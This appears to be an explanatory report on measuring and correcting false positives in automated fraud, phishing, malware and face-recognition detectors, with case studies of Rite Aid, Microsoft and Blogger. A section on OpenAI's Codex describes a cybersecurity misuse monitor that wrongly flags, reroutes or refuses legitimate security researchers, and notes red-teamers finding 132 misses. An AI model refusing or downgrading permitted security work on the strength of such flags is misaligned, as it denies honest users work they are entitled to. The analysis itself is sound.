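- A sandbox suits files and links. Some malware stays quiet there, as the 3CX malware would have done with its seven-day wait, so a sandbox tends to make correct blocks look wrong.
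- A delay suits emails and orders for goods. The operator holds the item for a day or two and checks it again once blocklists have caught up or the cardholder has had time to object. This misses slow frauds, and a legitimate message may be useless by the time it arrives.
- Expert review suits items that are too dangerous or too private to release, such as a suspicious login to an administrator's account.

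Operators can also estimate these errors statistically, without releasing anything they blocked. In *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, Tocker (2022) notes that holdouts are expensive and that regulations or the product itself sometimes rule them out. Tocker instead matches each blocked payment with allowed payments with a similar predicted risk of fraud, and uses their outcomes for the estimate. In a test on public card data, where the true answers were known, the best version was off by about 3 percentage points on average.

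The method depends on the blocked payments having close matches among the allowed ones. A detector that blocks everything above a threshold leaves few such matches for the payments it scored highest. The stated uncertainty ranges can also be unreliable. In simulations where the statistical model didn't fit the data, most of the methods gave 95% ranges that contained the true value only about 75% of the time.

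### Expert audits

An expert audit of 2,000 randomly chosen blocks lets no fraud through, but at ten minutes per block, it takes about 42 eight-hour shifts. It also records experts' judgments, which may differ from what would have happened without the block. Experts usually see much the same evidence as the detector, and they may defer to its verdict if they see that too.

Suppose 300 of the 2,000 audited blocks are wrong, and the experts recognise 60% of these but mistakenly clear 2% of the real threats. They would report 180 + 34 = 214 wrong blocks, or 10.7%, which implies 21,400 a day instead of the actual 30,000. Auditing ten times as many blocks would shrink the margin of error but not correct this bias. Audits will usually underestimate wrong blocks if experts tend to side with the detector, but would overestimate them if experts cleared too many real threats.

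A small holdout can correct a large audit. If experts also judge some released payments before the outcomes are known, the operator can measure both of their error rates. The corrected share is then

(0.107 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.15

The audit sample has to be random, even though investigators prefer the most suspicious cases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer that investigates only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. The insurer's model could fail to learn the true pattern no matter how many claims were investigated. Choosing claims at random, with a higher chance of selection for more suspicious ones, appeared to avoid the problem.

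Audits also take reviewers' time away from other work. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated random audits on three public collections of financial transactions. The system could approve or block automatically only where the audits gave enough evidence of a low error rate, and people reviewed everything else. For online shopping payments, auditing 5% left people with 27% of all payments to review. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%. With a limit of 5% wrong blocks, only one of the three collections ever provided enough evidence for automatic blocking.

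Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast that rate changes. Today's outcomes aren't known yet, and in principle they could all differ from last month's. An operator who relies on a three-week-old audit assumes little has changed since, and should say how much change the decision could tolerate.

### Appeals

Appeals are easy to count and can reveal a new fault within hours, but they are a poor measure of how many blocks are wrong. Suppose the 200,000 blocks affect 30,000 legitimate customers and 170,000 fraudsters, and 5% of the customers and 0.2% of the fraudsters appeal. That makes 1,500 justified appeals and 340 unjustified ones. The true error rate is 15%, but even if staff decide every appeal correctly, dividing the successful appeals by all blocks gives 0.75%, and dividing them by all appeals gives 82%.

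Doctors have the same problem and call it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive examination. With appeals, the people affected largely select themselves. They have to know they were blocked, find the form and think the effort worthwhile. A person whose email never arrived may not know it was blocked.

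The number of appeals can also change when the error rate doesn't. If the platform hides its appeal form behind two more menus, appeals will fall and the detector may seem to have improved. Sardine, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, suggests also tracking blocked users who come back and behave well. This counts some wrongly blocked people who never appealed, but it misses those who left for a competitor.

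### Estimating missed threats

When threats are rare, random samples are as weak at finding misses as they are at tracking drift. If 1 in 10,000 delivered emails is phishing, a reviewer who reads 2,000 at random has an 82% chance of finding none. Operators can search more efficiently by sampling higher-scoring emails more often and weighting the results as in a holdout. They can also use three less direct methods.

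A security team can measure how often a detector misses attacks by planting test attacks, because it already knows they are attacks. If the team sends 200 harmless imitations of phishing emails and the filter catches 180, its detection rate on them is 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Applying that figure to real attacks assumes that the imitations resemble them. They often don't, because testers tend to use published techniques that the filter's makers also know, so the measured rate is likely to be too high. The filter may also catch some imitations only because it recognises the testing service's servers.

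An operator can find missed threats by keeping passed files, or their fingerprints, and checking them again after a month with newer detectors, which can recognize threats discovered since. Suppose the original detector blocked 3,600 real threats in that period, and the rescan finds another 400 that experts confirm. The detection rate would be at most 90%. It could be much lower, because the rescan misses threats that nobody has discovered yet. Malware that attackers use against only a few victims may never reach a vendor's list. A rescan with a newer version of the same product may also repeat the original mistake.

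The overlap between two detectors can give an estimate of the threats that neither has found. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose detector A finds 800 confirmed threats, detector B finds 600, and 480 are on both lists. A found 480 of B's 600, or 80%. If A is equally good at finding all other threats, its 800 are 80% of the total:

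800 × 600 / 480 = 1,000

Together the detectors found 800 + 600 − 480 = 920 of the estimated 1,000 threats, so they missed about 80. Both detectors must examine the same items, so B has to run before A's blocks take effect. Experts also have to remove false alarms from both lists, since these would inflate the estimate.

The calculation assumes that the detectors' misses are independent. If A and B both use BitDefender's engine, they will find many of the same threats and miss many of the same ones, so the estimate will be too low. If A specialises in attachments and B in links, they will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. Even detectors from unrelated companies can miss the same threats. If there were another 400 threats of a new kind that neither could recognise, the three counts and the estimate of 80 would stay the same, but the true number of misses would be about 480. Planted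 attacks could reveal those misses only if the testers already knew about the new kind of threat.

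## Checking whether errors fall on particular groups

An operator can use a holdout or an audit to find that 15% of its blocks are wrong. That figure doesn't show whose payments or emails were wrongly blocked, and a system with a low overall error rate can still keep blocking the same kind of customer by mistake.

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a login system checks 100,000 honest people and wrongly flags 0.1% of one group of 90,000 and 0.5% of another group of 10,000. That makes 90 + 50 = 140 wrong flags, an overall false-positive rate of 0.14%. An operator with a limit of 0.2% would be satisfied, even though people in the smaller group are five times as likely to be locked out. That group receives more than a third of the wrong flags despite being only a tenth of the users.

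If the smaller group's error rate doubled to 1%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.19%, still within the limit.

Repeated checks add to the burden. If errors were independent from day to day, someone in the smaller group who logged in on 250 days a year would have a 71% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, compared with 22% in the larger group. Errors usually aren't independent, because whatever triggered a flag one day is still there the next. A few people may therefore be locked out repeatedly while most of their group never notice a problem.

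### Why two fairness measures conflict

An operator who finds a gap between groups has to decide what equal treatment means. Suppose a payment company checks 100,000 orders from each of two countries, A and B. Its detector catches 80% of fraud and wrongly blocks 1% of honest orders in both countries, but fraud is four times as common in A as in B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders | 2,000 | 500 |
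| Fraudulent orders blocked | 1,600 | 400 |
| Honest orders blocked | 980 | 995 |
| Precision | 62% | 29% |

The false-positive rates are equal and the precision is not. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows why, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × d

If a detector has the same precision and detection rate for two groups, its false-positive rate for each group must be proportional to b / (1 − b), the group's odds of fraud. To reach 62% precision in country B while still catching 80% of fraud, the detector could wrongly block only 245 honest orders there, or 0.25%. Honest customers in country A would then face four times the risk of being wrongly blocked as those in country B. The two countries could have the same precision and the same false-positive rate if the detector caught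 80% of the fraud in country B and only about 20% in country A, but no company would want that. Otherwise, matching both measures would require a detector with no false alarms.

If false-positive rates are equal, honest customers in every group have the same chance of being wrongly blocked. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group, which suits alerts that an analyst reads, since the analyst can treat them all alike. For automatic blocks, the false-positive rate seems the better one to equalise, because a wrong block harms the honest customer and nobody reviews the flag first. The cost rule for setting thresholds applies one break-even probability to every order, which generally equalises neither measure, so a company that insists on equalising either one will lose somewhat more money to errors.

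In security, attackers choose which group to resemble, a problem that lenders and employers have to a lesser degree. If the company raises its threshold for country B, fraudsters will start placing orders that appear to come from there. A more lenient threshold is safest for groups whose membership is hard to fake.

### How many cases a small group needs

Small groups produce few errors, and a rate calculated from few errors is unreliable. Suppose the usual false-positive rate is 0.1% and the operator suspects that one group's rate is 0.5%. A sample of 100 honest members would probably contain no wrong flags even if the suspicion were right. In a sample of 1,100, the operator would expect 5.5 wrong flags at the higher rate and 1.1 at the usual one. If the operator treated four or more wrong flags as a sign of a gap, it would detect a real fivefold difference about 80% of the time, and would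 have a 3% chance of a false alarm if the group's rate were the usual one.

Smaller gaps take far more data to detect. With the limit set at 15 wrong flags, it takes about 9,000 honest members to detect a doubling in the rate of wrong flags, from 0.1% to 0.2%, about as reliably.

The errors counted have to be separate mistakes, because fifty blocked copies of one newsletter are closer to one error than to fifty. An operator that tests 20 groups, with a 3% risk of a false gap in each, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one gap that isn't there, so it should confirm any gap on new data before acting.

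The operator also has to know which flags were wrong. If a group suffers 50 wrong blocks a month and a random holdout releases 1% of all blocks, the holdout will include about one of the group's wrong blocks every two months. The operator therefore needs to release or audit a larger share of blocks from small groups, then weight the results to correct the overall estimate.

### Rite Aid, 2012 to 2020

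The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of US stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took the company to court. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The account below comes mainly from the FTC's complaint (2023).

Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and software compared each face with a database of at least tens of thousands of suspects. When the similarity score passed a threshold, the system sent both pictures to employees' phones with an instruction. For most database entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

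Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match, so the decisions were not fully automated. But the alerts generally left out the score, and training materials barely mentioned that the system could be wrong. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe a customer or offer service, employees more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them.

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. The times and locations of alerts reveal other false matches. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the suspect's picture, though some of those matches could have been correct. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same suspect in a distant city that one person could hardly have caused both.

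Much of this was correlated error, caused by single bad pictures in a shared database. One entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 stores. Another, from a store in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that time. More than 99% of those alerts came from the Los Angeles area. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and all of the recorded outcomes were bad matches.

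### Where the false matches fell

Bias could enter at Rite Aid through where the company put the cameras and through how often the software was wrong. The evidence is stronger for placement. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone would have produced more false accusations there.

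Rite Aid never measured accuracy by group, so the FTC's evidence on it is indirect. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in mostly White areas, and so were alerts for suspects with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC's press release said false positives were more likely in Black and Asian areas, which is a reasonable inference from the scores but not something they show directly. The scores also don't show whether the software was less accurate on some faces or the stores had poor cameras or lighting.

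The inference does fit what was known about the technology. According to the complaint, many face-recognition products available in 2023 produced more false matches for Black or Asian people than for White people, and many made more errors on women than on men. In one incident that Rite Aid investigated, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. In another store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

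Unequal exposure can do more damage in systems that add up many weak signs. In Pollanen's 1,000-trait example, where 15 matches trigger a flag, an innocent person matches five traits by chance, on average. If closer surveillance of one neighbourhood raised its residents' average to six, the system would wrongly flag about 1,400 in a million of them, over six times the rate elsewhere. Requiring 20 matches would cut the rates to about 5 in a million in the neighbourhood and 0.3 in a million elsewhere, but the ratio would grow to 15. Pollanen concludes that adjusting the threshold can't eliminate such disparities. In this example, a separate threshold of 17 for the neighbourhood would bring its rate below the rate elsewhere, but the system would miss more real targets who live there.

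### What Rite Aid didn't test, and the remedy

Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, or ask its first vendor whether anyone else had. The vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. The company ran a pilot in a few stores without counting false matches, and when it changed vendors it again did not look for evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

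After launch, Rite Aid's first system had no means of recording whether an alert was right. The second one did, but Rite Aid didn't enforce its rule that employees record this. Two thirds of the outcomes were missing, so nobody could have calculated a false-match rate for the whole system, let alone for one group. By July 2020, most suspects in the database had no recorded name, so employees couldn't check those matches by asking for the customer's name.

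The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a judge signed in February 2024, bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any models built from them. If it uses another biometric system for security, or returns to face recognition after the ban, it has to:

- test the system before launch and at least once a year, under realistic conditions, and measure whether errors differ by race, sex, age or disability;
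- record for each alert whether it was wrong and what employees did;
- review the database at least monthly and remove any sample linked to two or more errors;
- tell people when it acts against them because of an alert, and investigate their complaints;
- stop using the system if it lacks good scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

The tests may use only people who have consented. These volunteers can state their own race and age, so the company doesn't need such records about its customers. But the tests need many volunteers. If the usual error rate were 0.1%, finding a fivefold gap would take about 1,100 in each group.

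The monthly review would have removed the Bronx picture, but perhaps too late. At the rate of the entry that caused 900 alerts in five days, one bad picture could trigger more than 5,000 alerts before the next review. A daily automatic check for suspects who seem to be in two distant cities at once would have caught it sooner without needing labels.

### Small publishers and unusual senders

Some of the people most harmed by a detector's errors have nothing in common except how they work. Suppose an antivirus product protects 50 million installed copies of various programs. Large publishers account for 49.5 million of them, and 2,000 small publishers have 250 copies each. If the product wrongly quarantines the programs of 100 small publishers, it removes 25,000 copies. That is only 0.05% of the total, but 5% of the small publishers have lost every installed copy. Counting errors by publisher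 as well as by copy shows this.

Zhu and colleagues found that many antivirus engines seem to treat scrambled code itself as a sign of malware. Small publishers who scramble their code to prevent copying therefore run an extra risk of having their software wrongly flagged.

Mail filters create a similar problem for unusual senders. A charity that runs its own mail server and writes to donors twice a year has little reputation for a filter to check. A scammer's new domain also has little, so threats are probably more common among little-known senders than established ones, and the conflict between the two fairness measures applies. Exempting all little-known senders would help scammers, who can register a domain for a few dollars. The filter could instead deliver a small number of messages from any new sender that passes authentication, and raise the limit as the sender builds a record. This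 would slow a mass phishing campaign with little inconvenience to the charity.

Account security can go wrong in the same way for people who connect from many places. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a user of OpenAI's forum argued that switching between office machines, remote workstations and cloud systems looks suspicious but is normal for developers. The post suggests giving more weight to an account's long-term behaviour than to its recent network connections. That would help established users but not new customers, who have no history, and someone who hijacked an old account would benefit from its good record.

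### Security researchers and Codex

Security researchers are the hardest group to treat fairly because their legitimate work can be the same as an attacker's. A company's own tester and a criminal may ask an AI model for the same exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Only the tester has the system owner's permission, and that may not be clear from the request.

OpenAI faced this problem when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of them. A slower reasoning model then sorts the content into low-risk, high-risk and harmful.

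OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track each account's risk over time. It could warn, restrict or ban an account. This monitor is separate from Auto-review, the Codex reviewer whose faulty instructions OpenAI withdrew in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, names GPT-5.2 as the fallback model. Users could regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and report mistakes with a feedback command. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone and planned, in most cases, to judge single requests instead of whole accounts. This would reduce the harm from a mistake, because one misread prompt would no longer downgrade the rest of a researcher's work.

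OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That is an average across all users, so the share could be much higher for one group. If security researchers produced 1% of the traffic and OpenAI rerouted a tenth of their requests, those rerouted requests would be only 0.1% of all traffic.

The figures closest to an error rate come from a test of the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed.

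| Content | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

So 63% of the flags on prompts and 76% of the flags on responses were wrong. These are not shares of Codex users. Precision in daily use could be higher, because ordinary traffic contains far more easy cases than this test did, or lower, because it also contains far fewer real threats.

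The test also can't show how many of the flagged users were honest, because experts labelled the examples by content. "High-risk" content includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning, which legitimate testers also need. When the monitor flags an authorised test of this kind, the result counts as a correct detection, even though it is a false positive by the definition that matters to the researcher.

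OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous activity, and it had some reason to. People hired to attack the monitor reported 132 cases that it should have blocked but didn't. Loosening the threshold for everyone would have let more such cases through, so giving verified researchers separate access was a sensible compromise. However, researchers then have to prove that they are legitimate, and some can't or don't want to show identification.

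### Codex after GPT-5.3

The rerouting to GPT-5.2 has ended. By 2 June 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, and a forum user was asking for GPT-5.3-Codex back (KenkoGeek, 2026). The successors have stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that the flagship model's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. If precision stayed the same, wrong blocks would also have risen roughly tenfold. The card also says the safeguards can cause friction for harmless users, who can retry a prompt on a less capable model.

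In September, OpenAI added a way to make GPT-6 Astra itself refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A researcher flagged by mistake may find the error harder to recognise from a refusal than from a rerouting notice, because the refusal can look like an ordinary one.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models face a wider risk. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a whole organisation can temporarily lose access over suspicious activity if it doesn't send a separate identifier for each user. At a company with 5,000 customers, one customer's legitimate security research could interrupt service for the other 4,999. If the company sends identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after warnings and human review.

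Individual complaints are weak evidence of how common mistakes are. In one, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 reported getting the warning after ordinary work on web pages. The forum reply said that some development work can resemble misuse, that only a manual review could establish the cause, and that details of the detection might not be available. Without those details, an honest user can hardly contest the flag or avoid another.

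Users may also mistake a wrongful restriction for a different problem. In a separate incident, Codex customers complained that their usage limits were running out too fast. OpenAI traced some of these reports to its abuse and fraud systems, which had wrongly restricted certain accounts. Anyone counting only appeals against fraud flags would have missed these errors.

### Monitoring when nobody records the group

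Most operators don't know their users' race or sex, and many have never recorded which publishers are small or which users do security research. They can still look for gaps:

1. Choose the groups and a stand-in for each before looking at the results. The FTC used the population around each store and suspects' first names. Other options are the language of a message, the age of a domain, the number of copies of a program, or the use of security tools.
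2. For each group, count the items checked, the flags, the actions taken and the flags that proved wrong. The number of items checked shows whether a group is under closer watch, as at Rite Aid.
3. Look for signs of error that need no labels, such as scores just above the threshold, one person in two cities at once, or a single entry that causes hundreds of alerts.
4. Run the detector on cases known to be harmless. These could be volunteers' faces, programs collected from small publishers, or authorised security tests. OpenAI, for example, could run its standard monitor in shadow mode on the work of verified researchers and have experts check a sample of the flags.
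5. Combine months until each group has enough wrong flags to judge, and report the uncertainty with the rate. If a group is too small even then, review its flags one by one.
6. Trace any confirmed gap to its cause before changing the threshold. Better cameras, more varied training files or a corrected rule can reduce a group's false alarms without letting more threats through.

Stand-ins blur the gap they are meant to reveal. Suppose a group with a 0.5% false-positive rate makes up 60% of the visitors at some stores and 10% at others, and everyone else has a rate of 0.1%. The stores' overall rates would be 0.34% and 0.14%, a ratio of 2.4 instead of 5. If the operator knows the two population shares, it can recover the real gap by dividing the difference in rates by the difference in shares:

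(0.34% − 0.14%) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.4 percentage points

which is the difference between 0.5% and 0.1%. The calculation assumes that each group's error rate is the same at every store. If the first set of stores also has worse cameras, some of the 0.4 points will belong to the cameras, and the operator should compare stores with the same equipment before blaming the software.

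## Stopping a faulty detector and undoing its actions

An operator who learns that a detector is taking wrong actions has to stop new ones and reverse the old ones. Reversal usually takes longer. Webroot withdrew its faulty rule after 13 minutes, but customers were still repairing computers days later.

### The steps in order

1. Notice a jump in automatic actions or in complaints, counted separately for each rule and each type of action.
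2. Work out whether a detector fault or a real attack is behind it.
3. Halt the action and keep the detection. The suspect rule goes on raising alerts but no longer blocks anything, and all other rules keep running.
4. Roll back to the last version known to work, and check on live items that the wrong verdicts have stopped.
5. Reverse the past actions in bulk, beginning with a small batch.
6. Tell the people affected what happened and what they may have missed.
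7. Look for real threats among the items released.

Operators have to stop the detector before they reverse its wrong actions, or it may repeat them. Stopping it is also faster, since a switch can work in seconds while a rollback may take hours.

Complaints help reveal a faulty detector only if people can see what it did to them. Suppose a mail service normally gets 5 requests an hour to release held messages, and a faulty rule starts holding 600 legitimate messages an hour. If 3% of the recipients ask for their message within the hour, requests jump to 23, which would almost never happen by chance. If the filter instead deletes mail silently and only one recipient in 600 finds out and complains, the count rises from 5 to 6, which is within normal variation.

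Operators sometimes suppress alerts that could reveal a faulty detector. On 5 February 2026, Microsoft began automatically suppressing many low-severity Defender alerts, including requests to release quarantined mail, according to adversarylab's *Microsoft is auto-closing your alerts*. A faulty phishing rule started quarantining customers' mail the same day. The timing was bad for administrators who relied on those alerts, but there is no evidence that the suppression delayed anyone's response.

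### A fault or an attack

A faulty detector and a new attack cause much the same jump in blocks, but an operator can use other clues to estimate the odds of a fault. Suppose one in five past jumps came from a detector fault, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The current jump began within ten minutes of an update, which is true of 90% of faults and 5% of attacks. That multiplies the odds by 18, to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance of a fault. If one rule accounts for nearly all the extra blocks, and that is three times as common in faults as in attacks, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1, or 93%. This is probably a little too high, because the calculation treats the two clues as independent and they aren't quite.

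A more direct test is to run the previous version of the detector on a few dozen of the flagged items and have an analyst examine the ones where the two versions disagree. This takes minutes if the old version is still available.

Even at 93%, there is about a one in 14 chance that the attack is real. That is a good reason to halt one rule's actions rather than the whole product, and to keep the alerts. A fault and an attack can also coincide, as when Microsoft's rule for real malware was too broad and removed DigiCert's certificates.

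### Records that make reversal possible

To undo an action, staff need to know what the system did, why, and how things stood before. The system has to record this when it acts:

- which item it acted on and where, such as the message and mailbox, or the file's fingerprint, folder and computer;
- the action and the time;
- the rule or model version behind the verdict;
- the earlier state, such as a file's permissions or the groups an account belonged to;
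- any further action that followed, such as a ban on a sender whose mail the filter had held;
- a way to reach the person affected.

The item itself must also still exist when the fault is repaired. If the repair takes eight days, a short quarantine period may end first, so staff should pause scheduled deletion as soon as they suspect a fault. Deleted items are harder to restore than quarantined ones. After a faulty Defender rule removed shortcuts from users' computers, a customer asked on Microsoft's forum whether the product could offer file rollback, as other products did.

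Of these records, the rule version helps most with bulk reversal. Suppose a mail service quarantined 100,000 messages in a week. A faulty rule caught 20,000 of them, including 400 real phishing emails, and other rules caught the rest, nearly all of which were threats. If each message is labeled with the rule that caught it, staff can find the 20,000 with one search. With only the dates, they would have to release everything or go through the quarantine by hand.

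Releasing all 20,000 messages at once would still be a mistake, because about 2% of them are phishing, twice the break-even point in the earlier email example. Staff should first rescan them with the previous version of the filter. If it catches 90% of the phishing, only 40 phishing emails remain among roughly 19,600 messages. That is 0.2%, well below the break-even point, so the remaining messages are worth releasing.

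Because of those 40, the operator's last step should be to keep a list of everything it released, scan it again a day or two later when blocklists have caught up, pull back whatever now looks malicious, and check whether anyone followed a link in it.

### Exchange Online, 5 to 12 February 2026

Microsoft's incident EX1227432 shows how slow these steps can be even for a large vendor. In Exchange Online, the company's hosted mail service, an updated rule meant to catch new attempts to steal passwords flagged thousands of legitimate links as phishing. According to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary post-incident report attributed the error to faulty logic in heuristic rules, not to a learned model. Users couldn't open the links in emails or in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and the filter quarantined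 some messages. Administrators received false warnings that someone had clicked a malicious link.

The timeline below comes from Microsoft's successive notices, collected in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February, 00:26 | The wrong quarantines begin |
| 5 February, 15:32 | Microsoft posts its first notice and is reviewing information from its support staff |
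| 5 February, 17:36 | It has put the affected links on an allow list |
| 6 February, 05:04 | It expects new messages to be unaffected and is preparing to release old ones |
| 7 February, 02:22 | Some customers report fresh quarantines |
| 7 February, 20:20 | It names an updated link rule as the preliminary cause |
| 9 February, 23:34 | A fault in unblocking some links holds up the release of messages |
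| 12 February, 00:31 | It confirms that the rule is quarantining no more messages |
| 12 February, 16:46 | It is still reviewing a small number of held messages |

The first notice came 15 hours after the fault began. Microsoft may have known earlier, but the mention of support information suggests that it learned of the fault from customers' complaints.

Microsoft first allowed individual links. This is quick and keeps the rule working against real phishing, but it helps only with links that staff already know about. A day and a half later, customers were reporting new quarantines, so the list of allowed links either was incomplete or hadn't taken effect everywhere. Petri's *Microsoft's Email Meltdown and 4,000 Accounts Hacked via Outlook Add-in* reports that Microsoft also disabled the rule, but this isn't in the notices, and it is unclear when it happened.

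BleepingComputer reports that further bugs in Microsoft's security signature systems delayed the rollback. The unblocking fault of 9 February may have been one of them. Staff discovered the faults in the tools for undoing a bad rule only when they needed those tools. An operator can find such faults earlier by rehearsing a rollback every few months. It could quarantine a few thousand test messages with a dummy rule, withdraw the rule and time the release.

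Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), says the incident ended at 14:00 UTC on 12 February, although the notice of 16:46 still described messages in quarantine. By the official times, the incident lasted seven days and nearly 14 hours. Microsoft didn't say how many users were affected, but it promised to review how it introduces link rules.

Customers could do little to halt the rule. Microsoft advised them to leave protection on, watch the quarantine and report mistakes, according to Geo News' *Microsoft's email security update sparks global communication issues*. This was sound advice because switching off the filter would have let real phishing through. An exception for a trusted sender might not have worked either. Microsoft said in a 2024 notice that the service blocks high-confidence phishing by default, despite customers' older overrides. This protects companies from careless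 exceptions but leaves the decision to halt a faulty rule largely to the vendor.

### Microsoft's other filter errors

Microsoft had repaired a similar mistake within an evening in May 2021, when it wrongly blocked several domains and quarantined mail from Google, LinkedIn and others. Živě.cz's *Microsoft 365 čelil problémům s e-maily*, a Czech news report, says that new mail was getting through about an hour after the company's first public message. Staff had reprocessed the old mail about three hours after that. They still had to unblock customers whom the filter had barred from sending because it had classified their messages as spam. If the operator hasn't recorded which verdicts led to which bans, releasing the mail would leave those customers unable to send.

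The errors of 2025 lasted longer. A machine-learning model marked mail from Gmail accounts as spam that spring, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. *M365 Service Status* (2025), Hiroshima University's copy of Microsoft's status page, describes what seems to be the same incident. It dates the wrong quarantines to 26 April and lists them as unresolved on 1 May. The errors from the heuristic rule of February 2026 took over seven days to clear up, even though engineers can read a rule more easily than a model.

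On 5 September 2025, an anti-spam service began flagging links inside other links. Microsoft counted more than 6,000 affected links in a notice that day, *MO1148487* (2025). Staff planned to unblock the links and then reprocess the messages, which is the right order. The incident was still open on the evening of 8 September, according to BornCity's *Anti-spam service blocks links in Exchange Online and Teams* (2025).

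On 2 September 2026, Defender blocked Google search links in emails and Teams for about seven and a half hours. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* (2026) reports that Microsoft resolved the problem at 10:17 UTC, but a BleepingComputer report reproduced by ThreatCluster says the company first acknowledged it at 10:30 UTC. At least one of these times must be wrong, so it isn't clear how quickly Microsoft noticed. The repair was probably simpler than in February because Defender checks a link when someone clicks it. Once staff correct the verdict, the next click works, and they have no held messages to release.

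Microsoft's large outage of 12 November 2026, which hit Exchange Online hardest, showed two other obstacles to recovery, although a detector fault did not cause it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the company's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a defect that had been in place since July, and that servers that came back failed again under the waiting traffic. The repeated failures are a reason to release held mail in batches. In a separate incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems, according to an internal memo described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft now aims to resolve incidents worldwide within an hour.

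### Notices that look like phishing

Scammers exploited the November outage by sending fake service notices. Some said the outage had held up the recipient's messages, which would be deleted within 24 hours unless the recipient clicked to restore them, according to iTnews' *Phishers quick to exploit extended M365 outage*. A genuine notice about wrongly quarantined mail could easily read the same way.

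Endicott reports in *Scammers are using Microsoft's massive Outlook outage as phishing bait* that genuine notices about Microsoft 365 don't send people to outside websites to recover mail. An operator can go further by leaving out links altogether and asking people to open their mailbox as usual. Restoring everything first is better still, because the operator then doesn't have to ask people to do anything. The notice should give the dates, because someone whose invoice sat in quarantine for a week may have missed a deadline.

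### Blogger, August 2026

On 4 August 2026, Google's automated moderation began locking legitimate sites on Blogger, its free publishing service, for supposedly spreading malware. The error affected hundreds of sites, and some vanished from the platform. Outsiders estimate that Blogger hosts around 200,000 sites, so less than 1% may have been affected. Google called the cause a bug but didn't explain it, so it is unknown whether a rule or a learned model failed.

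The pattern of complaints revealed the fault. A volunteer expert on Google's forum argued that so many blogs being locked for the same reason suggested a misclassification, according to Xakep's *Google случайно заблокировала сотни сайтов на платформе Blogger* (2026). The forum post had more than 500 votes from people with the same question when TechRadar published *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive*.

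Owners saw a red padlock and a button for requesting a review. They could no longer edit posts, settings or themes, so an owner who believed the accusation couldn't remove the supposed malware. If owners didn't appeal within about three months, Google could delete the blog permanently. TechRadar passed on advice to back up the content. The advice also warned against moving it to a new blog, which would break Google's terms, and against deleting the Blogger profile, which would permanently erase the blogs.

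Some owners got their blogs back on appeal and then lost them again, as SC Media's *Google mistakenly locks hundreds of Blogger websites* also reports. According to one affected owner quoted by Xakep, updating the home page or changing the template triggered the lock. If so, Google was restoring blogs before it had stopped the detector, and the next edit led to the same verdict. Google could have prevented this by marking each restored blog as reviewed, provided the mark expired when the content changed substantially.

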